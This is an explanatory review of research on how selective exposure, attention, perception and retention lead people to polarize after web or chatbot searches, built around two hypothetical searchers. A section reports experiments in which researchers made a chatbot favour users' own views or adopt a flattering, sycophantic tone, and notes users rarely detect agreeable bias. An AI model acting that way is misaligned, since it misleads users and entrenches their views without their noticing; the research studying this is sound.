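# Selective attention, perception and retention: how people polarize after the search query

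## The steps between a search and a changed opinion

In communication research, selectivity is people's tendency to favour information that agrees with what they already think. It can affect what they choose to look up, how they read it, how they weigh it, and what they later recall. It is one explanation for why people who look up a disputed question can end up with a more extreme view, even if the available information was balanced. Information that agrees with a person's existing view is called *congenial* (many papers say consonant), and information that disagrees is called *opposing* (or dissonant).

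Two hypothetical people, Marta and Joel, disagree about the minimum wage. Marta thinks a large rise would help low-paid workers, while Joel thinks it would put many of them out of work. Each turns to a search engine.

The first step is choosing a query. Marta could type "benefits of a higher minimum wage" and Joel "minimum wage job losses", but suppose both type the neutral "minimum wage effects on employment". The search engine shows them the same ten results, five for a rise and five against. Marta opens four, three of which favour a rise. She reads those three to the end and leaves the other after a paragraph. Joel opens two from each side and reads all four carefully, but he accepts the studies that found job losses at face value and looks for flaws in the methods of those that found none. A week later, Marta can quote a figure from her favourite article and only vaguely remembers that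 an economist disagreed. Joel remembers both sides about equally well. Both now hold their old views more firmly, Marta because she read and remembered mostly one side, and Joel because he judged the two sides by different standards.

The story has six steps, and most of the vocabulary of the field consists of names for a lean at one of them.

| Step | What happens | Name for a lean towards one's own view |
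|---|---|---|
| Asking | The person types a query or puts a question | Confirmatory querying: asking more questions that lean towards one's view than against it |
| Being shown results | The system selects and orders material | No name of this kind, since the person is not choosing |
| Opening | The person picks some results and passes over others | Selective exposure: favouring congenial material when choosing what to search for, open or follow |
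| Attending | The person looks and reads | Selective attention: looking longer at, or reading more of, congenial material among what is already on the screen |
| Judging | The person interprets and weighs the material | Selective perception: interpreting or judging the same material differently according to one's existing view |
| Remembering | The person recalls some of it later | Selective retention: remembering congenial material better, or more favourably, than opposing material |

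Selective exposure covers any choice of what information to look at, including confirmatory querying. Biased assimilation is a form of selective perception in which people rate congenial evidence as stronger than opposing evidence of equal quality, as Joel did if the studies were equally good. Selective perception also includes cases where people disagree about what they have seen, before they judge how strong the evidence is. The textbook *Communications Theories* (Severin and Tankard, 1979) reprints two reactions to a 1972 television advert in which the presidential candidate George McGovern chatted with disabled veterans. A McGovern supporter saw a man who cared about the veterans, while a supporter of his opponent, Richard Nixon, saw a man using them to get sympathy.

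### Where the lines fall

Whether a choice counts as selective depends on what was available. *Selective exposure* (Chernov, 2022), a review of the competing definitions, quotes one by the communication researcher Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick that requires the messages a person selects to differ systematically from the messages available. Three of the four pages Marta clicked were congenial, which shows a lean because only half of the ten results were. If eight of the ten had been congenial, three out of four would have been slightly fewer than she would get on average by clicking at random.

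This is why being shown results is a separate step. Repetto (2023), in *Attitudes in a Polarized World*, distinguishes processes that people initiate themselves from *de facto* selectivity, in which a person's surroundings supply mostly agreeable material even if the person has no preference for it. The distinction dates from the 1960s. Humanes (2019), in *Selective Exposure in a Changing Political and Media Environment*, recounts that the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and David Sears argued that people so often agreed with their media because the media around them carried more views they shared than views they opposed. This did not require anyone to reject contrary opinions. A one-sided page of search results could likewise show an unbiased person mostly one view.

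Researchers also disagree about whether selective exposure has to be intentional. In Chernov's collection, the political communication researcher Natalie Stroud defines it as people *purposefully* choosing messages that match their beliefs, while Knobloch-Westerwick's definition requires only a systematic bias. Click records can establish a bias but not whether people intended it, so most behavioural data can only meet the looser definition.

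Exposure and attention are the hardest two steps to tell apart. Severin and Tankard treat them as synonyms. Jakob Ohme and Cornelia Mothes, whom Chernov quotes, split exposure into two levels. A user first slows down over a post in a newsfeed, then clicks on it and spends time with the linked content. By the definitions in the table, the pause is attention, the click is exposure, and the time spent afterwards is attention again. Ohme and Mothes have a point, though, because people look at a result's headline before they open it. Attention therefore occurs twice, first to the list and then to the page, so the order of the six steps is a simplification.

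Many accounts don't treat attention as a separate step. EBSCO's reference article *Selective exposure theory* lists exposure, perception and retention as the three phases, which leaves it unclear whether skimming past an unwelcome paragraph belongs to exposure or perception. "Selective perception" is also used broadly. Some general reference works define it as failing to notice unwelcome material and forgetting it quickly, which combines attention and retention. This broad use has some basis in psychology, where perception has long included selection. In a 1964 definition that Severin and Tankard use, people "select, organize and interpret" what reaches their senses. Still, a claim that selective exposure did or didn't occur is hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers measured clicks, time spent or something else.

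The distinctions matter partly because a person who is biased at one step isn't always biased at the others. Severin and Tankard describe a Dutch study by Cleveland Wilhoit and Harold de Bock (1976) of *All in the Family*, an American comedy that made fun of a bigoted father. People who scored high on parental authoritarianism or intolerance of other lifestyles tended to avoid the programme, which is selective exposure. But those who did watch often understood that it was satire, so they showed little selective perception.

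### Where the scheme came from

The idea grew out of research on why propaganda and election campaigns changed so few minds. In *The People's Choice* (1944; Greek translation *H επιλογή του πολίτη*, 2025), the sociologists Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. They interviewed the same panel of about 600 people every month from May to November, which let them see changes that an ordinary poll would miss. The Democratic share barely changed, from 42 per cent of panel members with a preference in October to 41 per cent of those who voted in November, yet 13 per cent of the panel had departed from their stated plan in some way.

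Only 8 per cent of voters converted from one party to the other over the whole campaign. About 28 per cent had no preference in May and formed one later, and 15 per cent wavered but returned to their first choice. The late deciders were fairly predictable. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues used income level, religion and place of residence to work out which party a person was disposed towards. About two thirds of undecided voters disposed towards the Republicans had come round to the Republican candidate by October, and about three quarters of those disposed towards the Democrats chose the Democrat. The researchers compared the campaign to a photographer's developing bath, which brings out a picture already on the film. Their account of this "activation" has four stages: the campaign arouses attention, growing interest leads to more exposure, attention is selective, and votes crystallise.

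The people who switched parties were the least interested in the election and followed political coverage least. When they were persuaded, it was usually by someone they knew. So the voters most open to conversion were largely not reading the material that might have converted them. It is harder to say how far people deliberately chose material they agreed with. In the journal issue that Humanes edited, Matthew Barnidge and Cynthia Peacock point out that people in the 1940s often read a particular newspaper because those around them did. Much of the selectivity of that period would then be de facto, a result of circumstance rather than preference.

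In 1947 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley used American survey data to study why information campaigns fail, and gave several reasons that are now separate entries in the scheme. People seek out information that suits their existing attitudes, and they interpret the same information differently. People who have taken in the information also do not necessarily change their attitudes, so the last step, from remembering to changing an opinion, can fail too. Joel could remember every article accurately and still not change his mind.

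Joseph Klapper, then at Columbia University, turned these findings into a general theory. His best-known statement of it is the book *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), but he had already made the argument in *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (1957). He was writing against the "hypodermic" view of the media, in which a message goes into the audience and produces its effect directly. Klapper held that mass communication ordinarily works through mediators, the intermediate steps between a cause and its effect. These include people's predispositions, the selective exposure, perception and retention that result from them, the groups people belong to, and the opinion leaders they listen to. Most of these mediators push towards what a person already believes, so the usual result is reinforcement. He described the three selectivities as a "protective net" around the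 audience member that sifts, deflects or remolds what comes in. Severin and Tankard later described the net as three rings of defence: a person who can't avoid an unwelcome message, such as an opponent's argument in a televised debate, can still reinterpret it, and failing that can forget it.

Students learnt Klapper's theory as a slogan, "reinforcement, not change", which Times Higher Education's *Speaking Volumes* recalls from countless essays. The slogan oversimplifies the theory, because Klapper expected the media to change minds whenever the mediators were absent or themselves favoured change. He also thought the media quite effective at forming opinions on new issues, where people have no predisposition to protect. If the same holds for search, a person who has never thought about the minimum wage would be much easier to persuade than Marta or Joel.

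Klapper's evidence for reinforcement doesn't distinguish it from constancy. He cited the 1940 study as finding "reinforcement, or constancy of opinion" about ten times as common as conversion, and a study of the 1948 election in Elmira, New York, as finding it nine times as common. A woman who named Willkie in May and again in October may have become a fervent supporter, lost some of her enthusiasm, or ignored the campaign completely, and her choice of candidate doesn't show which. The ratios are good evidence that few people switched sides, but they don't show whether anybody's opinion grew stronger.

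### Three things called polarization

The word *polarization* is also used loosely. On a scale of opinions about raising the minimum wage, from −5 (firmly against) to +5 (firmly for), Marta might start at +2 and Joel at −2.

If Marta moves to +4 after her search, she shows *attitude polarization*, which means that her view has become more extreme in the direction it already had. To show this, researchers need to measure her view before and after the search on a scale that records how extreme it is.

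*Group polarization of opinion* means that two groups with different views have moved further apart, so researchers need to measure both groups at both times. Neither kind of polarization guarantees the other. If Joel softens to 0 in the same week that Marta hardens to +4, Marta has polarized, but they are still four points apart. Groups can also polarize when no individual does. Suppose a party has two members, one at −1 and one at +3, so its average is +1, and a rival party stays at −2. If the member at −1 changes sides and moves to +1, her party's average rises to +2 and the parties are further apart, although nobody has become more extreme in the direction they already leaned.

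Researchers sometimes also use "polarization" to mean a widening gap between how people rate congenial and opposing texts. Marta might begin by giving congenial studies 7 out of 10 and opposing ones 6, and finish with 8 and 4. Her opinion could stay at +2 throughout, or even move towards the middle, because a study she rates 4 out of 10 may still have some influence on her. Severin and Tankard cite a poll of 1,167 people after the first televised debate between Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter in 1976, in which 66 per cent of Ford's supporters thought that Ford had won, against 14 per cent of Carter's. The two camps judged the same debate very differently, but their answers don't show whether anyone became more attached to their candidate.

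Opinions can also polarize without any gap in ratings. If Marta had opened only congenial articles and judged each one with complete fairness, she would still have become more convinced, and it would be hard to blame her given the evidence she had read.

Many experiments on search and polarization record only what people typed and, at most, what they thought afterwards, so the steps in between have to be inferred. Lindita Camaj, also writing in the issue that Humanes edited, says little is known about how exposure leads to the forming of an opinion. She points to a study of a US election in which the people who watched the most television news also held the most extreme opinions of the candidates, and she takes this as a sign of biased processing after exposure. It may be, but people with extreme opinions may also just watch more political news. Search raises the same problem. Marta and Joel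 typed the same five neutral words and both came away more convinced, but a log of their queries wouldn't show what happened in between to convince them.

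## What studies of search queries have found

Marta and Joel typed the same neutral words, but people who disagree often word their searches differently. Researchers measure this by collecting queries and rating the slant of each one. Most of the older research on selective exposure instead looked at which articles people pick from a list. It shows how strongly people usually prefer material that agrees with their views, and when that preference disappears.

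### Picking articles from a list

In a typical experiment, people state a view or make a decision and then see a list of article titles, half congenial and half opposing. Researchers count how many of each kind the participants choose to read. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, combined the results of 91 studies of this general type, with just under 8,000 participants, in a meta-analysis. The average preference for congenial material was d = 0.36, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If people had to choose between one congenial and one opposing article, a d of 0.36 would mean that about 66 in 100 chose the congenial one.

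The preference was stronger for political issues (0.46) than for business decisions (0.20), and it disappeared when the articles came from people with no expertise. It reversed, to −0.39, when opposing information was more useful for the task, such as when preparing for a debate, though this figure is uncertain because it comes from only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis. Hart and colleagues conclude that people want both to defend their views and to be right, and that the situation affects which matters more. That may be why Freedman and Sears, who reviewed the laboratory experiments in 1965, found that about as many contradicted the preference as confirmed it.

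Hart and colleagues left out experiments on which questions people choose to ask, because a question that leans one way can get an answer that leans the other way. If Marta asks whether a higher minimum wage helps low-paid workers, she might learn from a good source that it doesn't. If she picks an article headed "Why the minimum wage should rise", she has a much better idea of what she will get. A slanted query therefore leads to one-sided reading only if the search engine returns slanted results.

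### How far queries lean

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, including the health effects of caffeine and the impact of nuclear energy. For each topic, participants then wrote the search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypotheses rated each term's direction on a seven-point scale, for example from caffeine's risks to its benefits.

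On all six topics, people's beliefs correlated with the slant of their search terms. The correlations were weak, from r = 0.13 to r = 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Most search terms had no slant. The share that were slanted was 9 per cent for crime rates and 34 per cent, the highest, for the economic impact of coronavirus.

The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, in a further study that let 713 people choose their own subject, a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 per cent said they had picked their search term to confirm what they already believed, and without them the correlation was still 0.31. People may search for what comes to mind. Someone who has heard that coffee is bad for the heart might type "coffee heart risks" with no wish to prove it. If so, this kind of querying would count as selective exposure by Knobloch-Westerwick's definition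 but not by Stroud's, because it isn't deliberate. Self-reports are weak evidence about motives, though, and few people like to admit they were looking for confirmation.

Squaring the correlations in these two studies shows that beliefs accounted for between 2 and 12 per cent of the variation in slant. *The search query filter bubble* (Ekström, Madison and colleagues, 2023) found a stronger relation among 54 people in Sweden. For each of eight political topics, participants saw six queries and picked the one they would normally use. Other volunteers had already rated each query from left-wing to right-wing. On every topic except Islam, participants tended to choose queries that matched their own politics. Political leaning, age and sex together explained between 12 and 39 per cent of the variation, with political leaning explaining most of that.

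The list of queries that participants had to choose from probably explains much of the difference. The six immigration queries ranged from "immigration a gain" to "immigration repatriation", and none had an average rating near the middle of the scale. Ekström and colleagues had looked at popular searches on Google Trends, but they left out the neutral ones, such as "immigration 2021", which were the majority, because they wanted polarizing material. Participants who would have typed a neutral query therefore had to choose a slanted one, and at least two said they might not have used any of the queries listed. Political topics may also produce more slanted queries than caffeine does, which could explain part of the difference.

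Leung and Urminsky compared Google searches across US states between the November 2020 presidential election and the January 2021 inauguration. The larger a state's Republican vote, the more its residents searched for phrases such as "Trump won" rather than "Biden won" (r = 0.53). But state-level data don't show who searched for what, and some people who searched for "Trump won" may have been checking a claim they doubted.

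### What a slanted query brings back

To test whether slanted queries produce slanted results, Ekström and colleagues entered their 48 queries into Google and printed the top six results for each. Fifteen new volunteers, who did not see the queries, ranked the six pages for each topic from most left-wing to most right-wing. The wording of a query clearly affected what Google returned, with a correlation of 0.60 between the slant of the query and the slant of the page. The volunteers only compared pages with one another, so the most right-wing page on a topic could still have been fairly balanced.

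Leung and Urminsky then tested whether such differences change what people believe. In six experiments with 1,658 participants in total, they randomly assigned each person one of two opposite search terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Participants searched for the term on Google and rated their opinion. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average before they search, so any later difference should come from the search. On every topic, the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of their assigned terms.

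| Topic | Share of people's own terms that leaned either way | Correlation between belief and slant (r) | Effect of the assigned term on belief (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Future petrol prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Bitcoin and society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 |

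The first column shows that most people don't use slanted queries, and the last shows how one can affect those who do. For nuclear energy, the assigned term made a very large difference, but only about one person in six had chosen a slanted term unprompted.

Leung and Urminsky also tested whether the assigned search term itself influenced people or hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. They gave 251 other people different caffeine search terms but showed all of them the same results, taken from a search for both benefits and risks. Beliefs did not differ by term, so the results, not the wording, had changed people's beliefs in the main experiments.

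In a seventh experiment, participants named a food or drink and typed their own search term into what they thought was a new search engine. Whatever they typed, it showed them Google's top ten results for either the health benefits or the health risks of the item. The 674 people in the final sample rated their item at 4.30 on average after seeing benefits and 3.62 after seeing risks. The paper prints an effect size of d = 1.97, which would be enormous, but this doesn't fit the reported test statistic, t(672) = 4.51. For two groups of about equal size, d is roughly 2t/√df, where df is the number in brackets:

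d ≈ 2 × 4.51 / √672 ≈ 0.35

The printed 1.97 is close to the standard deviation these figures imply, so it may be misplaced. An effect of 0.35 is modest, and smaller than most in the table.

These experiments show that one-sided search results change people's beliefs, which would happen even if everyone read and judged the results fairly. They don't show attitude polarization, because participants rated their beliefs only after searching, and any match between their search terms and their existing views was due to chance.

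### Web search compared with chat

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports an early test of whether people lean further towards their own side when they ask a chatbot instead of a search engine. The chatbot used a 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

In the first study, 115 people in the United States each researched one of three disputed questions: universal health care, cancelling student debt, or federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The researchers had collected 47 documents on each question, 18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral. Forty participants used a conventional search engine that listed matching articles with short previews. The other 75 used conversational search, in which a language model answers in writing over several turns. This system found relevant passages in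 the same documents, and GPT-4 summarised them neutrally. Thirty-seven of these 75 participants also got links to the sources. Everyone had to make at least three queries and then write an essay of 50 to 100 words.

Coders who did not know which system a query came from sorted all 391 queries into congenial, opposing, neutral and non-queries. Each participant then received a score for confirmatory querying:

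score = (congenial queries − opposing queries) / all queries × 100

Someone with three congenial queries and two opposing ones scores 20 per cent. Neutral queries count in the total, so one congenial query and two neutral ones give 33 per cent. Since most people made only three or four queries, a single query could change a person's score by 25 points or more.

The average score was 1.46 per cent for web search, 15.00 per cent for chat without links and 16.15 per cent for chat with links. Both chat groups differed significantly from the web group, meaning chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. The lean was still small. Chat users made about three and a half queries each, so a score of 15 per cent amounts to about half a query more for their own side than against it.

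The paper also reports that 20.16 per cent of participants' queries were congenial and 5.16 per cent opposing, a difference of 15.00 percentage points. It presents these as figures for all participants, but combining the averages of the three groups doesn't give that difference. The group that used chat without links had a difference of exactly 15.00 points, so the figures probably describe that group alone. If so, about three quarters of that group's queries took no side.

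The near-zero score for web search probably doesn't conflict with Leung and Urminsky's correlations, which show a weak lean. With only 40 people, the true average could plausibly have been anywhere between about −3 and 6 per cent, so a lean that weak would be easy to miss.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that chat might encourage confirmatory querying because people write longer and more expressive questions in conversation, which reveal more of their opinions. One participant called American colleges greedy and overpriced, then asked whether that wasn't the real issue, rather than debt forgiveness. People may also treat a chatbot partly like another person and share opinions they would never type into a search box. The experiment didn't test these explanations separately. The two systems also searched the documents differently, one matching words by sound and the other matching passages by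 meaning, so the same question could return different material.

The task may also have affected the results. Participants knew they would have to write an essay, and Hart and colleagues found a stronger preference for congenial information when it was more useful for the task. Anyone who saw the essay as a chance to defend their opinion had a practical reason to look for arguments on their own side. This could have raised scores in both the web search and chat groups, but it can't explain the difference between them, since both had the same task.

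### More slanted questions, but no more extreme opinions

Despite the difference in queries, participants' attitudes hardly changed. On a six-point scale, the average shift towards a person's original view was 0.03 for web search, 0.08 for chat without links and −0.08 for chat with links. The scale was fairly crude, because anyone who started at either end had no room to become more extreme. But people who had asked more slanted questions did not write more slanted essays either. Sharma and colleagues scored the essays as they had the queries, subtracting the share of opposing sentences from the share of congenial ones, and all three groups scored about 35 per cent.

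The groups did differ in how they judged new material. After the essay, participants read two articles that had not appeared in their search, one supporting their view and one opposing it, and rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale. Web searchers rated the supporting article 0.80 points higher than the opposing one. The difference was 1.79 points among people who had used chat without links and 1.89 points among those who had used chat with links. The gap in trust between the two articles was also wider after chat (0.79 without links and 0.89 with links) than after web search (0.35), although only chat with links differed clearly from web search.

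Sharma and colleagues count these gaps as opinion polarization, but they are not attitude polarization. Agreement also isn't a very good measure of biased assimilation, because someone who supports universal health care will agree more with an article in favour of it even if she thinks the opposing article is equally well argued. Trust is closer to a judgement of quality, but the evidence on trust is weaker.

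The study tested six hypotheses, which makes it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance. After a strict correction, only the difference in agreement would remain significant. The querying result, that chat encourages slanted questions, would narrowly miss the threshold, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

### When the model takes a side

In their second study, Sharma and colleagues biased the chat system. The slanted versions drew only on neutral documents and those for one side, and their instructions told the model to favour that side. The researchers had to tone down the bias after early trials, in which a strongly biased model gave opinions instead of answering questions and people lost interest. The paper's table lists 223 participants, although its introduction gives 213. Of the 223, 73 used a model biased towards their own view and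 75 used one biased against it. The other 75, who used the neutral model, were the chat users from the first study.

| Average result | Congenial model | Neutral model | Opposing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory querying | 42.92% | 15.57% | 12.33% |
| Shift towards original view | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Lean of essay towards original view | 51.69% | 34.79% | 15.58% |
| Gap in agreement with the two new articles | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |
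| Gap in trust in the two new articles | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

A model that favored participants' own views nearly tripled confirmatory querying. This difference is much larger than the one between web search and chat, and it would easily remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Part of the increase may come from the chatbot's answers rather than from a growing wish for confirmation, since a participant whose chatbot has just listed arguments for sanctuary cities may well ask for more of them.

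People who used the congenial model also moved slightly further in the direction of their original view, by about a quarter of a point on average. The difference from the neutral group was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). This shift is the closest result to attitude polarization in either study, but it isn't necessarily a sign of bias, because these participants were not seeing balanced information.

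An opposing model had much less effect. It barely changed people's queries or attitudes, although their essays were more balanced. The simplest explanation is that people wrote about the arguments they had just read without being persuaded by them. Participants made fewer than four queries on average, so a longer search might have had more effect.

Participants were also better at noticing bias against their views than bias in favour of them. Compared with the neutral group, those who used the opposing model rated it as significantly more biased against their side, but those who used the congenial model did not rate it as significantly more favourable to their side. If this holds outside the laboratory, users can't be relied on to notice when a chatbot agrees with them too much.

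The slanted versions changed both the documents and the instructions, so the study can't separate the effect of one-sided information from that of an agreeable manner. A later experiment, *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, varied the two independently. Participants saw search results that were either for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic, meaning flattering and eager to agree. The slant strongly affected attitudes, and the tone had a smaller effect. Both had less effect on people who had already come across ranked-choice voting, much as Klapper would have predicted.

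### Later comparisons of search and chat

No direct replication of the comparison between web search and chat seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest study, *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen et al., 2026), randomly assigned 194 people to a search engine or a chatbot running GPT-5 mini. Participants researched one of four familiar debates, such as whether schools should require uniforms, and could use anything their tool returned rather than a fixed set of documents.

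About two thirds of each group reported the same attitude before and after. Among chatbot users, 16.3 per cent came to hold their view more strongly and 17.3 per cent weakened their view or switched sides, compared with 17.7 and 14.6 per cent of search engine users. Neither tool pushed people mainly towards the extremes, and the results for the two groups were similar. However, with fewer than 100 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small difference. It also did not rate the slant of queries, so it does not show whether a newer chatbot still leads people to ask more confirmatory questions.

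*DeliberationBench* (2026), a much larger project, examined group polarization in 4,088 conversations about public policy between people and six language models. About 44 per cent of participants said talking to the model had changed their views on American political issues, yet the distance between Democrats and Republicans stayed almost the same (a change of +0.03, p = 0.71). In earlier deliberative polls, where citizens discuss the issues with one another, that distance had shrunk by 0.31.

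*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), the later work closest to the result on queries, reports an experiment with a catalogue of live events rather than political information. People who used chat searched in fewer of the catalogue's three categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre) and asked more often for things it didn't contain. The paper's proposed explanation is that people base their questions on what they think is available, and the results then reflect those assumptions. If this is right, chat can narrow a search even when the person has no opinion to defend, and a narrow set of political questions doesn't necessarily mean that someone is seeking confirmation.

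Sharma and colleagues logged some clicks and reading times, but they write that their study did not capture selective attention, perception or retention. They recommend eye-tracking experiments to find out how people take in the answers. Participants did rate the two new articles, but they had not found those articles themselves. The whole session lasted about 20 minutes, so it provides no evidence of what people remembered a day or a week later.

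## Selective attention: what people open, look at and read

Marta opened four results about the minimum wage and stopped reading the only one that opposed her view after a paragraph. A log of her clicks would show that she opened that article, but not that she barely read it. To detect this kind of selective attention, researchers need a record of what people paid attention to, but every kind of record they have is incomplete.

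### Ways of measuring attention

Eye-tracking gives the most detail. The device follows a reader's gaze and records fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The total length of the fixations on a search result or a paragraph is its dwell time. Eye-tracking studies usually have to take place in a laboratory, and the equipment doesn't work on everyone. Zillich and Guenther (2021), in *Selective Exposure to Information on the Internet*, had to drop 25 of their 123 participants, mostly for technical reasons such as black-rimmed glasses or heavy eye make-up.

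A larger problem is that a long look can mean different things. People look longer at text that matters to them, but also at text that is hard to follow. *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, an eye-tracking study of how people read arguments on both sides of a scientific controversy, warns that gaze doesn't show whether readers accept a claim or how good they think the evidence is. Joel, for example, read slowly through the studies he disagreed with, looking for flaws, so an eye tracker would make him seem more open to the other side than Marta. A short look is ambiguous too, since people may skip an argument because it is unwelcome or because they already know it. People can also rest their eyes on a text without taking it in, as Krämer, Hienert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Escaping the Filter Bubble*.

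Researchers can also measure dwell time without a camera by recording how long a page stays open or a post stays in view. This works for thousands of people at home, but it can't distinguish between someone who is reading and someone who has left the screen.

Clicks are even easier to collect. They show what people chose to open, which is strictly speaking selective exposure, but not what people learned from the list itself. Zillich and Guenther's participants looked at 850 search results and clicked on 309, so a click log would have left out nearly two thirds of the results they looked at. Some researchers instead cut each post short and record who clicks "Read more". That click is good evidence that someone wanted to know more, but it doesn't show how far they then read.

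Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It can show that the brain responded differently to two sentences, but interpreting the difference depends on earlier research that linked a particular rhythm to a particular mental process.

### Looking at a page of search results

The clearest evidence for selective attention in search comes from an eye-tracking study by Axel Ekström, Erik Olsson and a colleague. They showed 48 people with definite political views simulated Google results on disputed subjects such as climate change and migration, and controlled the political leaning of every link.

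Participants spent more time looking at links from their own side than at other links, though the evidence for this is fairly weak (p = 0.037). If people had no such preference, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in 27. The preference was greater among right-wing participants than left-wing ones. Both groups also tended to click on links from their own side, and the evidence for this was much stronger (p < 0.001). The order of the links did not affect which ones they chose.

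*Filter bubbles*, an article by the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, adds that people looked first at results that confirmed their beliefs, even when they then clicked on something else. Olsson thinks this could point to a partly unconscious bias. It's a little puzzling, because people usually have to look at a link before they know what it says. They may have recognised the source or a telling word out of the corner of their eye.

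Participants on both sides also looked less at links from sources they distrusted and chose them less often. This makes the main result harder to interpret, because people tend to trust outlets that share their politics. Someone who skips an opposing newspaper because she thinks it is unreliable will look just like someone who skips it to avoid its argument.

Laboratory experiments also can't show how much any of this matters in everyday searching. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, studied ordinary searches by volunteers in the United States around the 2018 and 2020 elections. The volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results on their screens. In the 2020 round, the researchers collected about 228,000 pages of results from 459 people.

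The researchers scored each news site from −1 (only Democrats shared its links on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans did). They then compared strong Republicans with strong Democrats at three points.

| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in the results Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites they opened from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
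| All the news sites they visited, by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the gap in what people opened was more than twice as large as the gap in what Google showed them. If people had clicked without regard to politics, the two gaps should have been about the same. The 2018 figures are harder to compare because the record of clicks started before people installed the extension, so it covered a longer period than the record of results.

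Even the larger gaps are small on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. The 2020 gap in opened links is about the distance between Newsmax and InfoWars, two outlets with strongly Republican audiences. After Robertson and colleagues accounted for what people had typed, strong Republicans still opened sites that leaned further right than those independents opened, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020, but strong Democrats did not differ significantly from independents in either year. Each score applies to a whole site, so someone who opened a fair-minded article on a partisan site would still count as leaning.

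The gap was widest in people's overall browsing, which includes going straight to a favourite site, so most of the sorting by party seems to happen away from the results page.

Google's ranking still affects what people see. In *Adapting the Selective Exposure Perspective to Algorithmically Governed Platforms*, Slechten, Courtois and colleagues (2022) asked people to look up social and political questions in a version of Google Search that recorded everything they did. Varying the ranking of the results clearly affected what participants saw, but they still managed to steer towards information that fitted their prior beliefs. They could do this at any stage, from wording the query to picking a result, so the experiment shows that people can work around a ranking but doesn't establish that selective attention caused the bias. The freedom to search again may also be why ranking mattered here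 and not in the Swedish experiment, where participants worked from results that the researchers had prepared.

Silston (2023) built a search engine for information about genetically modified foods. Searches that people typed, as they would on Google, reflected both their own beliefs and the general tone of media coverage, while choices from a menu reflected only their prior attitudes. Menu choices would therefore be a purer sign of preference than typed searches.

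### Searches and feeds where the bias was missing

Zillich and Guenther's study came closest to an ordinary search. Their 98 German students first read an article about either the benefits or the risks of self-driving cars, then had up to five minutes to find out more on the real Google. The researchers coded whether each search term, result and article the students viewed was positive, neutral or negative. They expected students whose views clashed with the first article to feel uncomfortable and look for material that supported their views. They found no sign of this in what the students searched for, selected or read.

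Almost all of the students' search terms (93.5 per cent) were neutral, and the most common was "self-driving cars". Of the 850 results they looked at, 740 were neutral, 94 negative and only 15 positive, so a student who liked self-driving cars would have had trouble finding material that agreed with her even if she had wanted it. On average, students spent 137 seconds on neutral articles, 42 on negative ones and 11 on positive ones, but these times reflect what was available more than what the students liked.

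The statistical test is also weak, because it could miss a preference for congenial material. Zillich and Guenther predicted the balance of positive and negative material from how far each student's view clashed with the article. Supporters who had read about risks and opponents who had read about benefits both scored high on this measure, but a preference for congenial material would take supporters towards positive articles and opponents towards negative ones. As the paper describes it, the analysis doesn't allow the effect to run in opposite directions in the two groups, so the two tendencies would largely cancel out. The study is therefore poor evidence that students had no preference, but better evidence that a real search on a subject like this turns up mostly neutral pages, which experiments with half congenial and half opposing articles leave out.

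In *Are you always ignoring attitude-challenging messages?*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues found a different pattern among 99 Chinese students. The students read imitations of feeds on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, about everyday disputes such as whether married couples should come from similar families and whether young people may slack off at work. Each feed had ten posts, of which eight, five or two supported the student's view. Each post showed only a title and two lines of text until the student clicked to open it.

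While skimming, students looked at about nine in ten posts from either side, for roughly a second and a half each. In the balanced feeds, they opened 49 per cent of the congenial posts and 48 per cent of the opposing ones. In the lopsided feeds, they opened a larger share of posts from the scarcer side. They opened 44 per cent of the congenial posts and 56 per cent of the opposing ones when the feed had eight congenial posts and two opposing ones, and 62 and 40 per cent respectively when the proportions were reversed. Reading time per post did not differ significantly between the sides.

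The students opened a larger share of the opposing posts (56 per cent of two) than of the congenial ones (44 per cent of eight). That is about 1.1 opposing posts and 3.5 congenial ones, so roughly three quarters of what they opened still agreed with them. When a page is one-sided, a reader has to strongly favour the other side to end up with an even mix.

Tian and colleagues attribute the result to the students' low involvement in the topics and to the Confucian ideal of the golden mean, which values moderation. They had no comparison group from another country and did not measure the students' motives, so the study doesn't really test either explanation. The students also rated their interest in the topics at 4.83 out of 7, which isn't especially low. A simpler explanation may be that after several posts making similar points, one that differs looks more informative.

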